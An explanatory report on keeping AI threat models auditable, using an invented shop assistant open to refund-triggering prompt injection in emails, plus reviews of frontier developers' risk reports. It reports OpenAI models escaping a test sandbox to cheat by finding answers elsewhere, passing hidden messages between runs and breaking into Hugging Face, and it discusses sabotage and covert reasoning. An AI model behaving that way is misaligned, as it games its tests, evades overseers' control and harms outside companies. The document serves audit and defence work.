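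| Part | What to record | For the shop, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Names, roles, dates, competence and interests | The engineers responsible for P1 and P2, and an outside security consultant, 12 October 2026. Neither engineer has training in LLM security, and both would have to build any extra safeguard. The consultant does not work for the firm that ran RT-1 |
| Reviewer | Who checked the content, and whether they also wrote it | The engineer responsible for P2, 14 October, who is also an author. No independent review |
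| Approver | Who put the document into force | Head of security, 26 October |
| Waivers | Exceptions, with a reason and an end date | The head of security allows the assistant to stay in use until 11 December without a test of A3, because the finance team compares refunds with returned goods every week |
| Software | Exact versions | P1 version 1.8, P2 version 3.2 |
| Model | The dated release, its settings and how the shop reaches it | helper-2, release of 10 August 2026 (an invented model), default settings, through the supplier's online service |
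| Instructions | The version in use | 5 October 2026 |
| Tools | What the model's output can set in motion | Refund requests and replies to customers |
| Data | What reaches the model | The subject and body text of emails. Order number, amount and date |
| Outside the scope | Parts that the authors left out | The card network and the employees who write the instructions |
| Status | Draft, approved, under review, replaced or retired | Approved |

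Status needs its own row because a version number doesn't show whether a document is a draft. The American cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a list of minimum contents for software inventories. CISA (2026) dates version 1.0 of the list to July 2021, version 2.0 to August 2025 and version 2.1 to July 2026. Version 2.0 was a draft for comment.

### What signatures and logs can prove

A version control system such as Git stores each version saved to it and shows exactly what changed between any two. It is weaker evidence of who made a change, because by default Git takes the author's name and the date from the author's computer, where the author can set them to anything. A person with enough permissions can also rewrite the history.

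A digital signature is a code calculated from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since it was signed with the secret key. The signature does not show that the signer read the file or that the key's owner was the person who used it. It proves the date of signing only if an outside service adds a trusted timestamp.

A tamper-evident log extends the hashing that the shop used to protect its test report. Each record contains the hash of the record before it, so if somebody alters a record, its hash no longer matches the one in the next record. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash in every later record. The person who runs the log could do this, so an outsider needs to hold a recent hash, as with the test report. An auditor can then detect any change to earlier records. The check would not detect a statement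 that was already false when somebody entered it, or an event that nobody logged.

Software inventories have the same weakness. The 2026 edition of CISA's list of the minimum information they should contain, released with 17 other organisations, expands that minimum from seven kinds of information to 17. The additions include signatures, hashes and a record of how the producer made the inventory. The list still has no test for missing components (TechInformed, *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*). A signature on the shop's threat model would likewise show whether anyone had changed its entries since signing, but not whether any had been left out to begin with.

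A small team can reasonably use version control with a history that no author can rewrite, and send a hash of each approved version to the outside security firm. A fuller log makes more sense where many people can change the system and a dispute is likely.

### Which format can hold all this?

In the conference talk *Understanding the Map of Threat Modeling Through the Lens of the TM-BOM*, Narayan (2026) says that threat models usually stay in the tool that produced them and go out of date as soon as they are finished. A standard file format would solve at least the first problem, because an auditor could open the file without buying the tool.

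Open Threat Model is a format from the security company IriusRisk for moving threat models between tools. OWASP Threat Dragon is a free drawing tool with its own file format. CycloneDX, also from OWASP, began as a format for software inventories, and its next version, 2.0, will cover threat models. The project plans for every conclusion in a file to carry the technique and tool behind it, a level of confidence, the location of the evidence, the time, and the party that asserts it.

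| What the record needs | Open Threat Model | Threat Dragon | CycloneDX 2.0, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| System diagram | Components, data flows and trust zones | A drawn diagram with trust boundaries | Zones, boundaries and data flows |
| People | An owner for the whole model | An owner, a reviewer and contributors for the whole model | The party behind each claim |
| Derivation of each entry | No dedicated field | The type of threat, but not the method | The technique and tool behind each claim |
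| Evidence for each entry | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | Its location, with a time and a level of confidence |
| Assumptions | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | The assumptions behind the design |
| Risk | Likelihood, impact and the effect of each response | Severity and status | Risk before and after the responses, and the target |

In the first two formats, a team can put almost anything into a free-text description, but software cannot then check whether the information is there. CycloneDX 2.0 would also let a supplier and an independent auditor record opposite conclusions side by side, each with its own evidence. That suits an audit well because the auditor's disagreement would stay in the document.

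CycloneDX 2.0 appears to be neither released nor ratified as of 5 December 2026. CycloneDX planned to release it in the autumn and expected Ecma International, a standards body, to approve it in December. The latest ratified edition is still the second, from December 2025, which corresponds to version 1.7 according to Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). Ecma's members approved the second edition at a meeting on 10 December 2025, according to board minutes of the Apache Software Foundation, so a vote on 2.0 could be days away.

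CycloneDX introduced citations in version 1.7 to improve traceability and attribution, which gives an auditor part of what they want. Version 1.7 has no native threat model, but a file can link to one or include it as an attachment. In the public discussion of the proposal, CycloneDX contributors reported that toolmakers saw Open Threat Model as a possible short-term answer and CycloneDX as the long-term one. One participant doubted that threat models belong in such a file, because customers want to know which risks remain and have little use for the analysis. That is a fair point about customers, but auditors need the analysis too, so a company may want a separate file for each audience.

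When Threat Dragon opens a file, it checks the file against a published schema. OWASP's *Threat Model Schema* explains that if the file does not match, the tool warns the user but still opens it. An auditor should therefore run the separate validation program that OWASP recommends. A match confirms only that the file has the right structure.

The shop does not need to wait for version 2.0. A text file under version control can hold every field in this reference, and the team can convert it later if each field has a consistent name.

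### Version numbers and identifiers

The histories of the public catalogues show what can go wrong when a list of threats changes. MITRE ATLAS has grown quickly:

| Release of the ATLAS data | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0, June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

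The first row comes from MITRE (2021), the second from MITRE ATLAS and the third from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI. A tactic is an attacker's aim, and a technique is a way of achieving it. If a team had finished its threat model in September 2025 and cited "ATLAS" without a version, an auditor two months later would not have known whether the team had considered 66 techniques or 84.

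The version numbers show little about how much changed. The release that added the maturity grades changed the first digit, while the one with 18 more techniques changed only the second. MITRE (2026) has since moved ATLAS to monthly releases, and the version the shop cites, 2026.07, is numbered by date. A dated number shows how old the cited version is, but a reader still needs the list of changes to find out whether any of them matter.

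The shop could use two-part version numbers for its own threat model. The first part would change when the team adds or retires an entry, reaches a different conclusion or covers a different version of the system. The second would change for new evidence, a change of status or clearer wording. Anyone who relied on version 1.0 would then know that they need to read version 2.0 but can probably put off reading version 1.1.

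Entries need identifiers that never change. OWASP's numbers are a poor model because they are ranks and change between editions. The label T1 should stay with the same threat even if the team later decides another threat is more serious.

### Retiring an entry without deleting it

MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, has a good procedure for retiring entries. In October 2020, MITRE moved a whole section on attackers' preparations into the main catalogue. It marked the old entries as deprecated, meaning that people should stop using them, but left them in the data. Deprecated techniques carry a notice on the MITRE website, so a reader who follows an old reference learns what happened to the entry.

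Keeping old entries also lets maintainers restore them. In October 2026, as part of ATT&CK version 20, MITRE restored a technique for delivering malicious phone apps that had last appeared in version 11.

Splitting an entry is harder because somebody must decide which new entry applies wherever a document cites the old one. In April 2026, MITRE divided the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". MITRE published a detailed list of changes, but nobody can tell from that list which of the two tactics another document's author had in mind.

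Suppose the shop starts accepting customers' photos, adds T2 for instructions hidden in images, and stops accepting photos a year later. The team should mark T2 as retired, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who decided. It should never give the label T2 to another threat. If the shop accepts photos again, the team can reopen the entry with its old tests. If a customer disputes a refund from the year the shop accepted photos, an auditor can see what the shop knew at the time.

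### What happens to threat models in practice

For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security specialists between August 2022 and February 2023. The specialists came from seven organisations in finance, transport, energy, shipping and the public sector, each with thousands of employees. They overwhelmingly agreed that threat modelling is continuous work that needs periodic reassessment, but in practice people rarely returned to a finished threat model.

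The interviews suggest several reasons. Security teams had little time for second visits because they had a backlog of important applications that were already in use without a threat model. Follow-up depended on the development team's willingness and the product owner's priorities. System diagrams were usually missing or out of date, and teams spent the start of a session redrawing them. Some specialists could not tell when a revision was due. They liked the idea of software that would prompt a review after a risky change, but none of the organisations had it.

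These specialists also valued the discussion more than the document. Several doubted that long reports were worth the effort, and many feared that compulsory threat modelling would turn into box-ticking. One predicted that under compliance rules people "will just not write stuff down anymore". An auditor can't use a discussion that nobody wrote down, so the best answer is to keep updates very short. A dated line that reads "New model, T1 retested, no change" takes a minute to write and lets an auditor find the test.

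The study is small, and its sponsor, the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, supplied the first contacts. People who agree to talk about threat modelling probably work in places that take it seriously, so the average organisation may update its threat models less often. The interviews also took place before most companies had built products on LLMs. Such products change more often, so a one-time threat model is a bigger problem for them. The study did find that when teams returned to their threat models regularly, the sessions became shorter and simpler.

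### Calendar reviews and revision triggers

A calendar review takes place on a fixed date, like the yearly and six-monthly reviews that some AI laws and codes require. It is easy to audit because the auditor only has to check whether it took place. But if the shop reviews its threat model every January and the supplier replaces the AI model in February, the document could be wrong for 11 months.

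A revision trigger is an event, named in advance, that obliges the owner to review the threat model. It works faster than a calendar, provided that somebody notices the event and recognises it as a trigger. Each one should therefore name a person who would see it in the course of ordinary work:

| Trigger | Who would notice in the shop | What to review first |
|---|---|---|
| A new release of the model | The engineer responsible for P1, from the supplier's notices and the weekly test emails | Every test result that depends on the model |
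| A new tool or permission, such as a power to change delivery addresses | The engineer who builds it | Elevation of privilege at P1, and the worst possible loss |
| A new source of data, such as photos or product reviews | The engineer who changes the prompt | Assumptions about what reaches the model |
| An incident at the shop | The finance team or customer support | The entry concerned, and why the safeguard failed |
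| A published attack or a change in a cited catalogue entry | The head of security, from the monthly ATLAS release | Entries that cite the same technique |
| An assumption that fails or expires | The owner of the assumption | Everything listed under it |

The fifth trigger could easily produce too much work, since ATLAS alone now changes 12 times a year. The shop can limit the trigger to changes in the techniques that its entries cite. For example, if ATLAS raised indirect prompt injection from Demonstrated to Realized, the team would reassess the likelihood of T1. The other changes in that release could wait for the next calendar review.

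Software can detect some triggers. The shop could have its release program compare the model named in P1's settings with the one named at the front of the threat model, and stop the release if they differ. This check takes only a few lines of code, but it depends on the shop using dated model names, and it cannot detect a change the supplier makes without changing the name.

Triggers also miss gradual change. A dozen small edits to the assistant's instructions may each look harmless but together let customers change how it handles refunds. A team therefore needs calendar reviews as well as triggers, to catch changes that nobody recognised as triggers. If a review finds nothing to change, the team should record that too, so that an auditor can tell the review took place.

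### When OpenAI's models left their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them with reduced safeguards inside an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere.

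The assumption that failed was, broadly, that a model under test would stay isolated from outside systems and from models in other test runs. The assumption was not careless, because OpenAI had tested the environment and the models escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about. Models in separate runs also found a way to leave each other messages, so one could continue where another had stopped.

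OpenAI had relied on this isolation in two other decisions. It left out the safeguards from its public products, and it did not extend to these tests the monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. If a threat model had recorded that both decisions assumed the tests were isolated, the first sign that the isolation was failing would have put both in question.

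There were several early signs. The technical report from OpenAI allows a rough timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees a model exchanging messages and gaining internet access that it should not have |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the same kind of activity. Staff on duty advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates a failure of the service that the models had misused, finds a serious intrusion and takes the service offline |
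| 7 July | The tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | The models find another way out |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion at Hugging Face |

The wording of a trigger would have changed the date of the review by about eight weeks. "Review after an incident that harms another company" would have required a review on 20 July, while "Review when there is any evidence that a model under test was not isolated" would have required one in late May. Axios put this delay in the headline of its report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that some of the signals should have led to an earlier response, but notes that their meaning is clearer in hindsight. Those who led the response on 5 July did not know how significant the messages between models were.

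A sensitive trigger will produce false alarms, and a large laboratory could not stop work for all of them. OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts, which requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, is a sensible compromise. The same principle would suit a threat model. Once there is evidence against an important assumption, the entries that depend on it would count as unproven until somebody checks.

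The repairs in early July show why a revision must address the assumption as well as the flaw. OpenAI blocked the known routes, and the models found another the day after the tests resumed. A change log that read "Flaw fixed, tests resumed" would have been accurate and would have left the belief in isolation untouched. A useful revision would record:

- the first evidence against the assumption and the date on which somebody acted on it;
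- the assumption in its old wording, and what replaced it;
- every decision that relied on it, such as the reduced safeguards and the gap in monitoring;
- what the team stopped, who may restart it and on what conditions;
- how the team will keep testing the new assumption.

The recorded cause may also need revising. OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later concluded the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The later explanation points to different responses, such as training models to stop when a task is impossible. The log should keep both explanations, because readers can understand the early decisions only if they know what people believed at the time.

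OpenAI also advises other organisations to stop assuming in their threat models that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or that human attention limits its pace. It adds that checking a safeguard once is not enough, because several unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap, and it recommends continually using AI to attack one's own safeguards. OpenAI sells such AI, but the advice fits its own experience, since its environment failed despite having been tested.

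### The shop's change log across a model upgrade

On 9 November 2026 the shop's supplier announces that helper-3 will replace helper-2. The engineer responsible for P1 rewrites the assistant's instructions for the new model. Before the switch, the security firm that ran RT-1 carries out a second test, RT-2, on a copy of the updated assistant.

The firm first sends the same 500 hostile emails. Two of them produce a refund request, compared with seven before, so the new model looks safer. But only one of the two is among the original seven. Six emails worked only on the old assistant, and one worked only on the new. If both versions were equally easy to deceive, each of these seven emails would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, would be:

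*2 × (1 + 7) ÷ 2⁷ = 12.5%*

One chance in eight is too high to rule out luck.

The firm then writes 100 new emails after studying helper-3's replies, and three of them succeed. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails in a week would obtain 30 refunds of $100, or $3,000. Because the firm tested only 100 emails, the true rate could be as high as about 8.5%, which would raise the weekly loss to $8,500. Both amounts are below the $10,000 a week that the head of finance accepted in October, so the response to T1 can stay the same.

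| Version | Date in 2026 | Trigger | What changed | Evidence and decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 October | First session | The team added T1 as a draft and rejected three related threats | Worksheet for all 40 pairs |
| 1.0 | 26 October | Draft complete | T1 came into force, with assumptions A1 to A4 | RT-1. The head of finance accepted a loss of up to $10,000 a week, and the head of security approved the document |
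| 1.1 | 10 November | The supplier's notice of 9 November | Status became "under review". No entry changed | The engineer responsible for P1 saved the notice and ordered RT-2 |
| 2.0 | 23 November | Switch to helper-3 | The scope became helper-3 (release of 2 November), P1 version 1.9 and the instructions of 16 November. RT-1 now counts as evidence about helper-2 only, and T1 cites RT-2 for the current model. A1 passed a new test on 18 November and expires on 18 February 2027. The team reviewed A2, A3 and A4 and changed nothing. A3 still needs its test by 11 December | RT-2, 18 November. The head of finance confirmed the same limit on 20 November, and the head of security approved the switch |

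The log lists a new test for A1 because A1's record required one after any change to the code that builds the prompt. The log also keeps RT-1, although the shop no longer uses the model that RT-1 tested. If the finance team discovers in January that the assistant paid a false refund on 15 November, an auditor will need version 1.1 and RT-1 to judge what the shop knew on the day of the refund.

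## How does an auditor test the record, and what have outside reviews found?

Suppose the shop's insurer sends an auditor on 1 December 2026, eight days after version 2.0 of the threat model took effect. The insurer and the shop agree that an outsider must be able to trace every claim in T1 to its evidence, and that the evidence must apply to the version of the assistant now in use.

### The finished entry

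The auditor receives T1 in this form, with links to the longer records behind each row:

| Part | T1 in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Threat | Text in a customer's email causes an unauthorised refund. Elevation of privilege at P1, by way of F1, F2, F4, F5 and P2 |
| System | helper-3 (release of 2 November), P1 version 1.9, P2 version 3.2, instructions of 16 November |
| People | Authors: the engineers responsible for P1 and P2, and an outside consultant. Reviewer: the engineer responsible for P2, so no independent review. Approver: the head of security |
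| Derivation | STRIDE by element, all 40 pairs, 12 October. The consultant raised the idea from OWASP's item LLM01, 2026 edition. The team rejected three related threats |
| Use of an LLM | drafter-4 turned the session notes into a description. The engineer responsible for P2 accepted it on 14 October |
| Evidence | Such attacks are possible: ATLAS case study AML.CS0037. P2 pays without an employee's approval: P2's code. An email can trigger a refund request: test report RT-2 (2 of 500 old emails, 3 of 100 new ones) |
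| Assumptions | A3: P2 never refunds more than $100 on one order (untested). A4: anyone can email as often as they like |
| Response | The $100 cap, and a weekly comparison of refunds with returned goods |
| Residual risk | Up to $10,000 a week. The head of finance accepted this on 26 October and confirmed it on 20 November |
| Limitations | Six, each with an owner and a date |
| Next review | 11 December, when the test of A3 is due, or any revision trigger before then |

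### Four tests of one entry

The auditor first traces claims back to their sources. For RT-2, the auditor reads the full report at the shop and counts the refund requests in the saved outputs. The counts match, and so does the security firm's own hash of the report. The firm also confirms that it ran only two tests for the shop, so the shop has not held back a worse result from that firm. The auditor then opens P2's code and finds that version 3.2 still pays without waiting for an employee.

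The claim about the size of the loss is less well supported. The shop's highest estimate from RT-2, $8,500 a week, depends on an unrecorded assumption that one successful email produces only one refund.

To trace forward, the auditor starts from the system and looks for the matching entries. The auditor works from a list of everything running in the shop's hosting account, because the diagram shows only what the team remembered to draw. P2 leads to T1, as expected. But the list also includes a data store where P1 keeps a copy of every prompt for 30 days, and no entry mentions it. The test of A1 involves reading a saved prompt, so at least one engineer knew about the store, but nobody added it to the diagram. The store holds customers' emails and order details side by side, which makes it a good target for a thief. Adding the store and the data flow into it to the diagram adds six pairs to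 the STRIDE worksheet, which lowers the team's coverage from 40 out of 40 pairs to 40 out of 46 (87%).

Next the auditor repeats part of the derivation. A specialist in LLM security lists threats for P1's six STRIDE pairs before seeing the team's worksheet. Six of the specialist's seven threats are on the worksheet. The seventh is an email that makes the model write extremely long answers, which runs up the supplier's bill. The team can add an entry for it, but one omission at one component is too little to estimate how many threats the team missed overall.

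For the last test, the auditor tries to disprove an assumption. A3 is the obvious choice because the limitations field lists it as untested. The auditor runs the shop's planned test on a copy of P2, and the copy pays both $100 requests because it ignores earlier refunds on the same order.

This result also undermines the loss estimate. If one email made the model output five refund requests for the same order, P2 would pay $500. At the 3% success rate of the new emails in RT-2, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would get 30 × $500, or $15,000, which exceeds the limit the head of finance accepted. The rejected threat of a secretly trained model also depends on A3, so it needs another review.

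The auditor concludes that T1's sources support the threat but not the accepted loss. The audit report should also state that it applies only to version 2.0 as it stood on 2 December, and that the auditor repeated the derivation for only one of ten components. The safeguard described in T1 did not work, but the entry was documented well enough for the auditor to find the fault quickly.

### How many entries should an auditor check?

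The shop could have every entry checked this way. A large company may have hundreds, so an auditor has to take a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 60 entries at random from 600 and finds no errors. If 5% of all entries had errors, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The largest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean sample comes from:

*(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%*

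The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%, or 30 of the 600 entries. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by its size approximates this upper limit, giving 5% for 60 entries and 1% for 300. A single error among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor chose the sample at random, decided beforehand what counts as an error and noticed every error in the sample. An auditor who notices only half of the errors could claim only that the error rate is below about 10%. The calculation also treats all entries alike, although one bad entry about a catastrophic threat matters more than 20 bad entries about spam. A sensible auditor checks every entry about the most serious threats and samples the rest.

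A clean sample doesn't show whether entries are missing, because the auditor can only draw entries that exist. The auditor can take a second sample from a list of system components and look for those without any entries. The auditor might catch the prompt store this way, but not the long-answer threat, because P1 already had an entry.

### How developers present frontier threat models

Outsiders can read at least parts of several frontier threat models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four threats: sabotage by an AI model with access to an organisation's systems, AI that automates research, the production of known chemical and biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. For each, Anthropic describes the threat, the models concerned, their abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risk from novel weapons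 "low" with substantial uncertainty, and the other two risks "very low but not negligible".

An appendix gives the criteria for choosing these four. Anthropic looked for threats that are highly likely and would do great damage, that AI clearly makes more dangerous, and that are plausible given history. It also considered whether work on one threat would help with others, and how hard it would be to get early warning. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. An auditor would want to know which it did for each threat.

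The report handles some contrary evidence well. Its case against sabotage rests partly on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, cannot do much complex reasoning without writing it down. Yet the model scored highly on a mathematics test without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic discloses the score and attributes it to leaked test answers, so readers can judge the explanation.

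One assumption in the report soon became outdated. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 differs only moderately from Opus 4.5, so experience with the older model is partial evidence about the newer one. That argument would be much weaker for Mythos Preview, which followed within months and Anthropic later described as a large jump in capability. In a threat model, the assumption that a new model is similar to the previous one needs an expiry date, just as A1 does.

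Anthropic's August report set out its argument about misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) as numbered claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and the report noted that many of the later claims would fail if this one did. This kind of dependency makes an assumption useful to an auditor. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a detailed commentary, accepts several of the claims but rejects the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic considers eight pathways to harm, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. The commentary argues that dealing with eight threats listed in advance is weak evidence about unlisted ones, much as a student's marks mean less if the student saw the questions beforehand. It also finds it odd that the main threat models leave out cyberattacks.

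Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could become dangerous without further safeguards, and the company's reports compare test results with those levels. An auditor needs to check the levels as well as the results, because a model can stay below a badly chosen level and still be dangerous. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. An auditor of a safety case has to check whether each piece of evidence supports the step of the argument that relies on it.

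Test results need their own documentation. STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025, covers evaluations of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, developers should explain which threat a test concerns and what result would indicate danger. They should also describe how they built and graded the test, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how people performed on the same tasks. Finally, they should report the results with their uncertainty and explain how the results affected the final judgement. A developer could do most of this without publishing dangerous questions. STREAM improves how tests are reported but doesn't ensure that a test suits the threat.

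### What METR saw and disputed

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Before writing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic (2025) had removed text that could reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse its models, and asked METR and an internal team whether the redactions were appropriate. This gives the public an outside opinion on passages it cannot read.

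For the later sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that the public version left out, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help.

METR was more critical of the part of the February report about automated research. Anthropic's older tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rates each disagreement by severity and describes the changes METR expected:

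| What Anthropic did | METR's objection | Severity | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold | One of the 16 never directly answered the question | Significant | Disclose the missing answer |
| Left the word "modest" out of its description of the software improvements | This slightly overstates the survey's results | Minor | Add the word |
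| Offered "unlikely", defined as below 50%, as the lowest answer | The real probability could be anywhere from 0% to 50% | Significant | None |
| Used AI research as an early indicator for other fields | The report needs an argument that AI research would become dangerous first | Significant | None |
| Ruled out full automation of research | Partial automation could still speed up AI progress dramatically | Significant | None |
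| Questioned only the employees whose answers implied more risk | They might feel pressure to lower their answers | Minor | None |

Five employees at first gave answers other than "unlikely". After Anthropic contacted them, four agreed that the model fell short of the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR could tell that the apparent agreement came after a follow-up because another Anthropic document, the system card for Opus 4.6, included the original answers. For future surveys, METR recommends more participants, neutral wording and an answer such as "below 1%".

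METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A conclusion can therefore be correct even if its record is inadequate, and an auditor should report on the two separately.

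The section on automated research had no marked redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on an unpublished survey, unpublished tests and internal records, so counting redactions would not have shown how much evidence the public lacked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a better form of disclosure. METR states at the start that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

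### The part that nobody reviewed

METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic later found a serious omission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the correction in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the safeguards that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it acknowledged that the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and it raised its risk rating for February from very low to low.

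An outside reviewer who read only the February report might well have missed this too, because the report did not cover the platforms. The shop's auditor found the prompt store by starting from a list of what was running. A frontier developer could similarly list every way anyone can reach a model, with the safeguards that apply to each. A reviewer could then pick routes from the list and check them.

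Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the August draft. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The model took 24 minutes to write a review that called the draft largely faithful but one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected to fully redacting an incident that it considered highly informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not revise the report to address them in detail. A model can compare a draft with far more internal material than a human reviewer could read in the same time. But Anthropic's own model is not an independent reviewer, as Mythos 5 pointed out in its review, and it can check only the records it receives.

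### When a safety case misleads

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod already had a safety case. According to a summary of the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, and another company, QinetiQ, had an independent role. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

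The inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained that the authors had left 40% of the risks without a proper response, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in the work, and few knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the exercise became paperwork.

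This is the strongest case against relying on documents, because a thick file can reassure managers who would otherwise have inspected the aircraft. Haddon-Cave also found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. He cites similar evidence from the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry, where a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. An audit of T1 that checked only the signatures, dates and links would have missed the broken cap.

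The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" somewhat resembles METR's argument from months of public use. But a clean history is good evidence only when the danger would have shown up in it. Somebody would probably notice if a model were automating a whole field of research, whereas a fuel leak near a hot pipe could go decades without causing an accident.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by the organisation that runs the system, with a major role for the people who use and maintain it. He wanted them to be called "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion. His advice counts against a threat model in which every entry has pages of supporting detail. Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, suggested that the main document could instead point to the methods and to where the details are. The shop's one-page version of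 T1 does this, but nobody from customer support helped to write it, so it falls short of Haddon-Cave's recommendation on who should take part.

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and did not want to abolish them. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The problem was poor work, which abandoning the document would not have fixed. Unwritten reasoning is also hard for others to correct. METR could dispute Anthropic's count of survey answers because Anthropic had made a specific claim and shared the details. The shop's auditor could test A3 because the team had written it down. In both cases, though, the document was useful only after somebody looked beyond it.

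### Independence, access and time

METR's reviews also show how much control a developer can keep. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review of automated research and, because the process was a pilot, could also veto publication, but it did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. Until then, a reader can't tell whether the published reviews are typical, because a vetoed review might never become public.

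Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy on risk reports sets reasonable standards for reviewers, who need expertise in dangerous capabilities, a reason to be candid, and no financial interest in the company. But Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if a report meets two conditions. The report must cover models that have reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, and its redactions must be so significant that the public cannot judge the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August report.

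In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as its own risk teams, and the right to publish. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports objections from people who work on audits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that auditors who share an office and a social life with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Edwards still expects the choice of redactions to be political and commercial.

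Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Auditors can talk to people and still follow the rule against relying on spoken assurances. For example, the engineer responsible for P2 can tell the auditor where to look, and the auditor can then check the code. Companies could reduce the risk of capture by rotating auditors and having someone outside the company review their conclusions. Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would be expensive and would draw on a small pool of experts.

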